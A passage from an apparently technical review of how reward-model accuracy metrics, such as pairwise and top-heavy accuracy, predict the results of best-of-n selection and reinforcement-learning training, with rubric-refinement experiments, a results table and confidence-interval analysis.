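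Even so, all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. The results were similar with a different gold reward model, with another set of prompts, and with a GPT model judging the trained models' answers. Reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than their accuracy on examples from the training prompts. This supports building test pools from the prompts a developer plans to use.

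Harm-aware accuracy is a weak test when the rejected responses are much worse than what the language model usually writes. Most overseers will score such responses below the model's average, so the metric will count almost none of the overseers' errors. The test responses should therefore be about as good as the model's own.

Another experiment by the same team shows that closer agreement with a graded gold scale isn't always better for training. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was already much easier for the model, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. With some other instructions, only the half-point reward worked.

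### Accuracy among good and bad responses

Zhang and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, implies that accuracy among the best responses matters most in strong training. They tested this by improving rubrics step by step. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing any responses. It then compared pairs of responses and added criteria that distinguished them. Some pairs came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and others from a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the final version used pairs from several strong models.

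Zhang and colleagues measured how often each version agreed with the gold judge on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model. They also used each version to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

| Responses used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy on stronger model's pairs | Accuracy on weaker model's pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health prompts |
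|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One pair from the good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One pair from the better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |

Across the five versions, the win rate on general prompts has a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on the stronger model's pairs and 0.79 with accuracy on the weaker model's. Both kinds of accuracy mostly rose together, so the rows where they moved in opposite directions are the informative ones. Replacing the good model's pair with one from the better model raised accuracy on strong responses, lowered it on weak ones, and raised the win rate by 3.3 points, which fits the theorem. Replacing four pairs from the better model with four from several strong models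 lowered accuracy on strong responses, raised it on weak ones, and still raised the win rate by 1.0 point. Neither comparison is decisive, because accuracy measured on 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of about three points.

The training curves give the theorem more support. In long runs on health and finance prompts, models trained with the less refined rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse. Models trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

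GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the improvement could come from rubrics that match its judgments more closely. HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written rubrics, gave partly independent evidence. Scores on it rose from 0.300 with the first version of the rubrics to 0.351 with the last, although the version refined with one pair from the good model scored only 0.291. All these results come from a single base model.

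### Top-heavy metrics or whole-ranking metrics

For best-of-n selection, the argument for top-heavy metrics doesn't depend on these correlations, because gold quality at the n the product uses is itself the outcome. The correlations are needed to justify the metrics for training, where the evidence is mixed.

Zhang and colleagues' results support metrics that emphasize the top of the ranking, as does Wen and colleagues' finding that pairs of an excellent and a middling response best predicted reinforcement learning results. Harm-aware accuracy is a milder version of the same idea, since it ignores many errors among below-average responses. However, pairwise accuracy and AUC did better than best-of-n summaries in the PPE experiment. Two reward models that were equal at selection also had very different effects in Shum and colleagues' training runs.

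Differences in the strength of training could explain some of the conflict. Stronger training makes accuracy at the top of the ranking matter more, so a whole-ranking metric could better predict the results of a short run, and a top-heavy metric those of a long run. An unstable run may also fail before accuracy at the top has much effect. None of these studies tested this explanation by comparing the metrics at several strengths of training with the same overseers.

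The small number of overseers is an even bigger limitation. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for three of the correlations, calculated by treating the reward models as independent.

| Study | Reward models | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, preference training | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
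| Shang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 13 | 0.40 (upper limit of the results) | −0.19 to 0.78 |

The intervals for the two training studies overlap from 0.22 to 0.78, so the correlations of 0.77 and 0.40 don't show that one kind of training is more predictable than the other. The 0.77 is probably also too high, because it is the highest of more than 70 correlations that Frick and colleagues calculated for different combinations of metric and prompt type, and the highest of that many is likely to be inflated by chance. Wen and colleagues' 90 pairings reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide less information than 90 independent pairings would.

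Comparing two metrics requires even more overseers. Suppose two metrics have true correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with training results, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. An experiment would need about 90 overseers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The training studies in this section have at most 17 overseers each.

A smaller experiment could work if researchers chose pairs of overseers with the same pairwise accuracy, where one makes its errors near the top of the ranking and the other near the bottom. They could match the spread of the two overseers' scores so that a difference in spread doesn't make the language model train faster with one of them. They could then train the same model separately with each overseer, several times and at several strengths, to test directly whether errors near the top do more harm.
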